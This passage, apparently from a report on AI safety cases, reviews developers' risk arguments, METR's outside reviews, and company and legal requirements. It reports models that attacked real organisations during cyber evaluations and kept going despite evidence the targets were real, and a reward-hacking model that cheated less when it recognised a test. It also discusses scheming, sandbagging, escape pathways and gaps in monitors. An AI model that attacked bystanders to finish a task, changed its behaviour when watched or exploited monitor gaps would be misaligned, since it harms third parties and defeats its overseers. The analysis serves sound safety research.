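| New chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short, with some uncertainty | Yes, but a weak one |
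| Much faster AI research | Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI in September | Hardly |

The last row has changed since September. In a November securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The argument about new weapons is an inability argument with a small margin. In testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found weaknesses that it considered disqualifying because they limited the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. A safety case could argue in steps that making a new weapon requires certain kinds of expertise, that the model lacks some of them, and that the team using it can't get them elsewhere. Tests can support the claim about the model,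 but the claim about the team is much harder to support because a well-funded group might hire the missing experts. Anthropic had already found in June that the judgement to rule out this capability was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

The problem is worse when models have mastered a test, because a perfect score can't show how far beyond the test a model's ability extends. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026). Harder tests help for a while, but Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

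Because the developer bears the burden of proof, an inability argument can fail before anyone shows that the system is dangerous. In cybersecurity, the argument had failed by the time OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

A structured inability case can still establish that a model lacks a particular skill, provided that the model scores low even after testers have tried hard to raise its scores. Whether the harm requires that skill remains largely a matter of expert judgement.

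### From tests of safeguards to an estimate of risk

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes inability cases for models that lack dangerous capabilities, and cases based on safeguards for models that have them. The general release of Claude Fable 5.2 relied on safeguards in this way. According to Anthropic, strong protections in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer the model to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

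Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could use tests of safeguards to estimate risk. Their top-level claim is that an AI assistant does not increase a given risk above a threshold, such as a number of expected deaths per year. They assume the attacker is a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The assistant refuses harmful requests, and filters check its inputs and outputs. The company bans suspicious users and repairs weaknesses every 24 hours.

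Experts first write a set of requests representing what the novice would need to ask. The developer then pays a red team to attack its safeguards by trying to get useful answers to these requests. It records how many requests each member gets answered and how long this takes. Banning members' accounts would keep interrupting their work, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts.

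The developer puts these times into a model of risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage if one succeeds. *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how common attempts of that length are. The developer calculates R for a world with the protected assistant and for a world without any assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

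Suppose 50 novices try each year, each gives up after 60 days, and a success would kill 1,000 people. The red team finds that evading the safeguards takes 40 of the 60 days. Each novice then makes only as much progress as they would in 20 days with an unprotected assistant.

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
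| Assistant without safeguards | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1 in 2,000 | 25 |

The protected assistant adds 20 expected deaths per year. If somebody published a trick that got past every safeguard at once, the assistant would eventually add 495.

The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to exploit the failure. They chose the one-month deadline and the simulation's inputs for illustration.

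Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They assume, for example, that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. They admit that some of the assumptions are false but think a developer could choose cautious versions of all of them. Too much caution, however, would produce false alarms.

Two pieces of Clymer and colleagues' evidence have become weaker since 2025. They argued that the assistant would behave in use as it did in tests, partly because it couldn't cause large-scale harm on its own and partly because models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Astra's hacking ability undermines the first reason in cybersecurity, and evaluation awareness weakens the second. A month is also far too long to wait if an attack takes hours, a problem they left open. Their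 approach works much better for slow projects by human novices than for cyberattacks.

When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, its term for the worst kind of trick for getting past the safeguards. To use this finding in a safety case, the company would have to say how long its testers had searched and how that compares with the time real attackers would spend.

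A structured misuse case can establish how much effort skilled people needed to beat the safeguards, and an outsider could repeat the test. The rest depends heavily on judgement. In seven places, the example relies at least partly on expert assessment as evidence, including for the number of misuse attempts and the damage they would do. Doubling the assumed number of attempts would double the estimated risk, even with the same safeguards.

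### Trustworthiness and the debate sketch

A developer who argues that a model could cause harm but wouldn't has to show that its good behaviour in tests will continue in use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe two obstacles. A rare input may trigger a failure that never appeared in testing, and circumstances may change in a way that alters the model's behaviour, for example by giving it a real chance to escape.

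They suggest handling rare failures by having other models, called watchdogs, monitor the agent. If an agent and two watchdogs each independently misbehave once in 1,000 actions, all three will misbehave together only once in a billion. To support the assumption of independence, the developer has to rule out common causes, such as shared training data, a trick that works on all three, or a decision by all three to wait for the same opportunity. They rate arguments of this type as moderate in strength, because nobody can be sure the list of causes is complete.

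Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to get further by using theory about training. Like Larch, their system does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It is slightly better than people at this work, so they can't reliably tell whether its answers are correct. During training, one model therefore defends an answer by splitting it into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A simulated human judge settles the final point, and training rewards the models accordingly, with the aim of making honesty the best strategy.

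The trained agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it sends back a research paper, and staff reset the data centre. The company uses the paper only if it comes out as true in several further debates. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the models to play the game about as well as possible.
2. Models that play this well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
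3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the company uses the system.
4. The system can't do unacceptable damage with so few errors.

Several assumptions underneath these claims lack proof:

- The models must have tried every strategy that would earn them a high reward. A model that wanted to keep a good counterargument from people might never use it, and training can't reinforce what never happens. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to guarantee that this wouldn't occur.
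- A debater must not be able to win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. They believed that a new form of debate would prevent this.
- Small changes in the estimated probabilities must not change the final answer. They left the evidence for this assumption blank. If it fails, their form of debate should give no answer instead of a wrong one, which is safe but not very useful.
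- The human judgements, and the simulation of them, must be free of large systematic errors.

A low average error rate is also not enough to show that damage will be small, because a model could concentrate its bad actions in a few runs. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions per run, one action in 1,000 is bad, and sabotaging a paper takes five bad actions in the same run. If the bad actions are independent, about two runs in a million will contain five or more. But if a scheming model groups its bad actions, it can sabotage one run in 25 at the same error rate. With two runs a day, that is more than two sabotaged papers per month. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets and repeated checks to make such coordination harder, and they limit the sketch to settings in which a few errors can do little harm.

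In 2025 they concluded that the argument was "not strong with current techniques". Developers still support claims about their models' aims mainly with alignment assessments, which produce overall judgements. A structured trustworthiness case can currently show which assumptions would have to hold and prove some of the links between them, but confidence that a particular model has no harmful aims still comes from judgement.

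Deference arguments have the same weakness, because a developer has to show that the AI adviser is trustworthy before relying on its advice. Anthropic's August risk report already includes a review by Claude alongside the company's own assessment. Joshua Clymer has described a longer chain, in which people check a first AI system, which helps to build and check a stronger one, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. Small doubts about each step would add up, because every step has to hold. The structure shows how trust would pass between systems, but people would have to judge the first one themselves.

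### Greenblatt's argument against expecting high assurance

High assurance means justified confidence, open to outside checking, that the chance of a severe harm is very small. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, argued that AI companies are unlikely to achieve it if powerful AI arrives soon. He had in mind AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, and a limit of perhaps 0.25 per cent on the existential risk from a company over its whole lifetime. If a company builds and uses such AI within four years, he put its chance of making an adequate safety case at under 20 per cent. His premises were roughly these:

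- The company would have to protect the model's weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He thought no company was likely to manage this within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.
- The company would have to deal with the risk of scheming, and existing tests can't rule it out. He saw perhaps a 15 per cent chance that the evidence would be good enough to lower his estimate of that risk to around 3 per cent. Getting from there to 0.25 per cent would require a further twelvefold reduction.
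- Restricting and monitoring the model might not provide that reduction. He saw about a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible at an affordable cost.
- A breakthrough that let researchers read a model's reasoning from its internal workings was very unlikely in time.
- Earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of safety research. But about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases themselves, in case they sabotaged the research.

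If favourable evidence about scheming and a tenfold reduction in risk from control are independent, his figures put the chance of getting both at 0.15 × 0.6, or 9 per cent. This doesn't account for security, and getting both would still leave a risk of 0.3 per cent. His estimate of "under 20 per cent" allows for other routes to success.

The argument is well structured, but every number in it is one person's judgement. Greenblatt thought that other respected researchers might be two to four times as optimistic as he was about scheming and still be unable to rule it out. Models that recognise tests have since made good test results harder to interpret, which supports his view that scheming is hard to rule out. His conclusion also depends on the strict risk limit. He thought a safety case for a 5 per cent risk was more achievable, though it would probably need the same level of security.

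He also predicted that companies would not, on their own, pause until they could make a high-assurance case, because a pause of many years would leave them unable to compete. He didn't think a relatively responsible company should pause in most such situations, since it could use its models to reduce the risk from less careful competitors. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 shows that a company may accept a short pause for safety, but it is little evidence about whether a company would accept a pause of years.

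### What an incomplete case is good for

Clymer is more optimistic than Greenblatt, but they disagree less than it seems. He thinks developers could become more than 90 per cent confident, and perhaps more than 95 per cent, that a superhuman system is safe if they had a couple of years for careful research. That would still leave a risk of 5 to 10 per cent, 20 to 40 times Greenblatt's limit. Like Greenblatt, Clymer expected high assurance against extinction-level threats to be at least five years away.

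An incomplete safety case can direct research. Writing the debate sketch gave Buhl and colleagues a list of open problems that became the basis for the alignment part of the AI Security Institute's research agenda. The sketch shows, for example, that improving the judges in a debate would achieve little if the models were holding back their best arguments during training. Without it, a researcher might have spent a year improving the judges without realizing this.

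Greenblatt shares Leveson's worry about confirmation bias and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases are meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies to the versions AI researchers have produced. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues had already suggested another remedy, in which regulators have outside experts write a "risk case" against the system and consider it alongside the safety case. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, so its decision has little bearing on using both.

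Failing to make a case can also be informative. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that it may be useful to know that we can't understand a highly advanced AI system. If Larch's developer can't support the claim that Larch has no harmful aims, it knows not to give Larch any access that would be safe only if the claim were true. The developer might still be able to show that Larch can't alter research data without review, and let the engineers use Larch under that restriction.

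A safety case helps only if the developer is willing to restrict or withhold the model when the argument fails. Greenblatt doubted that most companies would do this, and so preferred work that could produce clear evidence of danger. Such evidence might persuade governments and the public even if it did not stop the company.

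## What developers' published risk arguments show

Anthropic publishes incomplete cases of this kind as risk reports, in which it states and defends its estimate of the risk from its models. Bowman and colleagues wrote the first in October 2025, as practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. It covered Claude Opus 4 and any later model that met certain conditions, which included Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against routes to harm that would require long, highly reliable work without detection, and less against other routes. The reassurance against routes that require long work weakens as models get better at long tasks.

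METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, wrote the outside assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw drafts with and without redactions. It thought the process came much closer to the rigorous outside scrutiny it wanted, but warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. When it reviewed the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete.

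### How Anthropic divides up the risk

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and describes the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2. Staff used Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The section on misalignment concerns a model that uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm, which form four pairs:

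- The model undermines safety research, by holding back effort or by deliberate sabotage.
- It helps future misaligned models, through their code or their training data.
- It escapes the company's control, on outside computers or inside the company's own systems.
- It does damage in other organisations, either AI developers or major governments.

Anthropic then divides the risk from these pathways by kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is misalignment the company has reason to think exists. Unknown severe misalignment, which could contribute to one of the eight pathways, is either pervasive or context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment affects so many situations that it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

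For each kind, the risk is a product of three terms:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic rates most of these terms in words and supports the ratings with numbered claims:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm | Unprevented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
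| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (claim 4) | See previous column | Low (claim 5) |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the argument claim by claim and says that both the three-way split and the formula are accounting identities. They are true by definition, so they provide no evidence that the risk is low. They are useful for showing which estimates the conclusion needs.

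Ratings in words make the multiplication hard to check. Suppose two directors at Larch's developer both accept that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that its harm is "somewhat likely" to be prevented. The first takes these to mean 1 in 100 and 60 per cent, so the chance that such misalignment exists and its harm is not prevented is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 per cent. The second takes them to mean 1 in 1,000 and 80 per cent, and gets 0.02 per cent, which is 20 times lower.

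### The eight claims

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. This is an inability argument, based on the models doing badly in tests of abilities such as reasoning without writing it down. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise those tests. Studies of the models' internal activity provide some reassurance that doesn't depend on what the models write.

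One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It accepts that many of its other claims would then fail.

Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic's models had misbehaved, but as far as the company could tell, they did so to finish their tasks. The company cautioned that it is inherently hard to detect when a model is holding back effort, and that it had not yet reviewed transcripts from a test in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets.

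Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, combines four lines of evidence. Anthropic drew a weaker conclusion from each one alone:

| Line of evidence | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
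| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

Each line of evidence has its own supporting argument. For example, Anthropic had deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their misconduct was not subtle. It inferred that ordinary training was unlikely to produce misalignment on that scale, and that staff would notice if it did. But combining four moderate conclusions into a strong one requires an overall judgement of how far the four lines could be wrong together. At least two of them depend on Claim 1, because earlier models' good records and favourable assessments are much weaker evidence if models can hide misconduct.

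An Anthropic experiment illustrates the difficulty with the fourth line. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They then gave it coding problems it could not solve honestly. When they presented the problems as a test for reward hacking, the model cheated significantly less and often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. The same framing made no significant difference to cheating by the version without the extra training.

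Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the alignment assessment. Mowshowitz replies that it probably undermines the assessment more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters. He also worries that training may have fitted the models to the assessment in subtle ways. Claude raised a similar concern in its review, which Anthropic published in the report.

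The evidence is thinner when a new model first goes into internal use. Anthropic tried Model 2 in a few better-controlled settings before using it more widely. Its review at that stage was short, consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and had to rely largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

Claim 4 extends the argument to context-dependent misalignment, with less confidence. Anthropic adds that a catastrophic plan requires many steps to go right, and that current models are not capable enough to carry one out. Mowshowitz objects that the context that triggers misbehaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. This is a serious problem for the division into pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, because such a model could be dangerous across most of its work and still pass every test. It would fall under claim 4, where the evidence is weaker.

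The part of claim 5 about reversible harm from internal use is the most clearly structured. It has four steps:

1. A model that caused such harm would probably try many times.
2. Many of the attempts would take place where monitors operate.
3. The monitors would probably detect at least one.
4. Staff would probably then prevent the harm.

If each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 66 per cent chance. The probability of the third step depends heavily on the number of attempts. If monitors have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, they have a 92 per cent chance of noticing at least one of 50 attempts, but only a 14 per cent chance of noticing at least one of three.

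A METR staff member searched for weaknesses in the internal monitoring and found several new ones. All were less severe than those Anthropic already knew about, so the result is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic also relies in places on work it has not yet done. It wrote that "such mitigation should be possible" for the pathway in which a model hides flaws in code, and that it would pay for this mitigation if required. Mowshowitz asks what would trigger that spending.

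Claim 6 is that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be prevented. Mowshowitz disagrees, because misalignment that is still unknown has already escaped detection. He is right about safeguards that depend on noticing something wrong, but access limits could still prevent some of the harm even if nobody knows that the model is misaligned. Anthropic's formula uses the share of harm left unprevented when pervasive misalignment exists and every test has missed it. Monitors that work well on ordinary misconduct may do much worse then.

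The last two claims deal with risks outside the three-way split. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are enough. Mowshowitz objects that preparing for eight listed dangers teaches a company little about how it would handle an unlisted one. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, partly because few people would want to cause a catastrophe. He replies that someone could plant a flaw for a modest purpose and get a much worse result than they intended.

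### From "very low" to "low"

The cybersecurity incidents already mentioned led Anthropic to raise its rating from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, as SiliconANGLE reported.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but chose the higher rating of "low" because it had become less certain. The rating therefore came from an overall judgement rather than from the eight claims. This was a sensible precaution, since the incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt the argument as a whole, but readers can't tell which claim had become weaker.

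The structure did let Mowshowitz find an inconsistency that he could not have found in a bare verdict. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be smaller than this one part of it. If "low" means the same thing throughout, the claims can't support an overall rating of "very low".

Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium", though he noted that nobody had strictly defined the ratings. The eight claims left him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments and assumed these were the best Anthropic could find. A detailed argument can therefore make readers less confident in its conclusion. This may tempt developers to publish less, though Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld.

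### What METR accepted and what it faulted

In May 2026, METR reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report, on the risk that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

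Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

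A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose Larch's developer asks 20 of its engineers, chosen at random, whether Larch could do a junior researcher's job. Nineteen say no and one leaves the question blank. If the developer counts the blank as a no, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 14 per cent of its engineers would answer yes. If the engineer who left it blank would have said yes, the limit rises to about 22 per cent.

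METR's objection to the reasoning was more important. Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before that point. By August, Anthropic was using a threshold that covers this possibility, which is met if AI doubles the pace of progress. It had also added a test called CoBench, in which models try to diagnose problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 per cent of them. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

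Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR's verdicts on the August report followed a similar pattern. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a fairly light review, done for METR in October and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it was published without redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

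In November METR reviewed the risks from automated research again, with access to a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Anthropic had reported in August, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached the threshold of a doubled pace. METR thought it plausible that they already had. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while risk is still low, but crossing it would have been a reason to prepare sooner.

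METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's risk argument for Opus 4.6 but rejected the reasoning, and described other grounds for the conclusion. Some of these did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so they could not have justified the release. A regulator who required a sound safety case before release would have had to refuse permission, even though the model turned out to pose very little risk of this kind.

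This kind of agreement also provides little support for the next decision. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly because the model wasn't capable enough to automate research, and models are becoming more capable. If a developer keeps reaching correct conclusions through inadequate arguments, its record may reflect the limits of its models more than the quality of its risk assessments. In that case, its methods wouldn't really be tested until it had a model without those limits.

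Giving reviewers better access doesn't necessarily make the argument easier for everyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can't see this evidence, so it has to rely mainly on METR's overall judgement of it.

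### The incidents as a test of the claims

The cybersecurity incidents that changed Anthropic's rating also provide a rare check on the argument, because they happened before the report's cut-off date of 15 July but nobody at the company knew about them then.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the company began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Some of these runs dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had been set up incorrectly.

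The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's systems. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

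Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while preparing records for METR. The incident had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic at first considered the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context, were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from a real system. Anthropic now attributes the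 incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The incidents affect claim 2 most clearly. The models misbehaved while trying to complete their assigned tasks, which is a known kind of misconduct, but Anthropic acknowledged that the consequences were more severe than any it had previously reported. The damage was still far below a catastrophe. In the most serious case of data access, Claude reached several hundred rows of a company's records. The incidents are therefore a reason to raise the estimate of expected harm from known misalignment, but they do not show that the expected harm is high.

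The test that Anthropic had not yet reviewed in August supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs by the AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. That is about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's search. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's search covered several models and many runs in which Claude may never have gone online. But they show that a very low average rate can hide a high rate in one setting.

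This also matters for claim 4. The worst behaviour appeared when a model was hacking as instructed, saw conflicting evidence about whether the target was real, and could not solve the exercise within its intended limits. Before July, this was unknown context-dependent misalignment, and Anthropic had never tested that combination of conditions. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits' failure also weakens the fourth line of evidence for claim 3, although the incidents showed no sign of pervasive misalignment or of goals beyond the assigned task.

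Claim 1 holds up better, because Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. But the incidents show that claim 1 isn't enough to support the arguments that use it. An absence of observed misconduct is good evidence only if models can't hide misconduct and somebody is looking for it. Here the misconduct was in the logs for up to six months, and nobody noticed until a rival's disclosure prompted a search. Mowshowitz used this to question Anthropic's confidence that it would notice dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

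Anthropic can fairly reply that claim 5 is about monitoring internal use, while the incidents took place in an outside partner's environment, where the models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The company has since added live monitors, which reliably caught the behaviour in later tests. However, a separate new monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Inferring "at least one detected" from "many attempts" therefore requires evidence from each environment where models work.

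The incidents are an awkward example for claim 7 because none of the eight pathways describes a model that attacks bystanders to finish an exercise. Anthropic was listing routes to catastrophe, so leaving out a smaller harm was not a mistake in itself. But a model could also cause a catastrophe as a side effect of pursuing its task, and Mowshowitz thinks the pathways concentrate too much on intentional harm.

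Anthropic has added tests based on the incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. Since they were correct about that, the results don't establish how often they would attack a real system.

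## What company policies and laws ask developers to show

METR could point out weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments, but it could not stop the company from using or selling a model. The developer's own policy and the law determine whether a weak argument has any consequences. Policies and laws differ in whether they require a developer to state a precise claim, give an argument for it, let outsiders review the argument, and hold the model back if the argument fails.

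### Anthropic's move to regular reports

Anthropic once promised something close to a safety case. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, the company would write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

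Version 3, from February 2026, instead requires risk reports every three to six months. This has a clear advantage over a duty that starts at a threshold, because the reports are due whether or not the company accepts that a model has crossed it. Others may disagree with the company's judgement, as when METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed a threshold that the company said they had not.

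But version 3 also weakened the consequences if the argument fails. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early overview of three developers' policies, found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that version 3 drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that a company can raise industry standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier, a position it may lose if it stops alone.

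This explains why Anthropic would not want to bind itself, but it doesn't answer Calvin, because a promise to stop is useful to outsiders only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that it can stop without a promise, but nobody outside the company could have required the delay.

### Google DeepMind's safety case reviews

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level, at which it could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Staff must show how they have reduced the risk to a manageable level, and a governance body inside the company must find the safety case adequate. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the critical capability levels for AI research.

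This is close to traditional practice, since it includes a claim, an argument and someone with the authority to reject them. However, that person works for the developer, and "manageable" is not quantified. The reviews also start only once a model reaches a critical level. If Larch fell just short of the level for AI research, the developer's 500 engineers could use it without a safety case. The finding that it fell short would rest on capability tests, and Larch might have held back in those.

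### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply while a model is in training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. The company was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the documentation should cover:

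- **Alignment training.** People and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents find and repair faulty tasks that would reward cheating. Staff also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security protect the sandbox and the research computers that run it, and red teams keep attacking them. The company stores tamper-proof records of what its agents do.
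- **Monitoring.** Monitors should catch known kinds of misalignment with few misses. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a deadline, the training run pauses automatically.

The automatic pause is unusual because it stops training without anyone having to agree that there is a problem. But it triggers only when alerts go unacknowledged, so an engineer could keep the run going by acknowledging every alert immediately without investigating any.

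After the training team has written its argument, someone from another team looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately, and writes up both in a dissent report. This resembles the appointed critic discussed earlier, except that the training team has to respond.

Senior leaders then review the safety case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Suppose there are three reviewers, and each independently objects to half of all dangerous runs and to one safe run in 20:

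| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can veto | 87.5% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must object | 50% | 0.7% |

The veto catches many more dangerous runs but also causes more false alarms. It would help less if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they are executives who have read the same document and worry about the same competitors.

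Under the guidelines, the leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documentation, and auditors should get enough access to check it. The company should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them within weeks.

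### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for the most complete argument. Companies that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk, normally by the time they release the model in Europe. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. It must also include any reports from independent evaluators or explain why there were none.

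A signatory doesn't need the AI Office to accept the report before release. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the company or restrict the model afterwards. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risk from internal use of their models. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it can't block a release over a weak safety argument.

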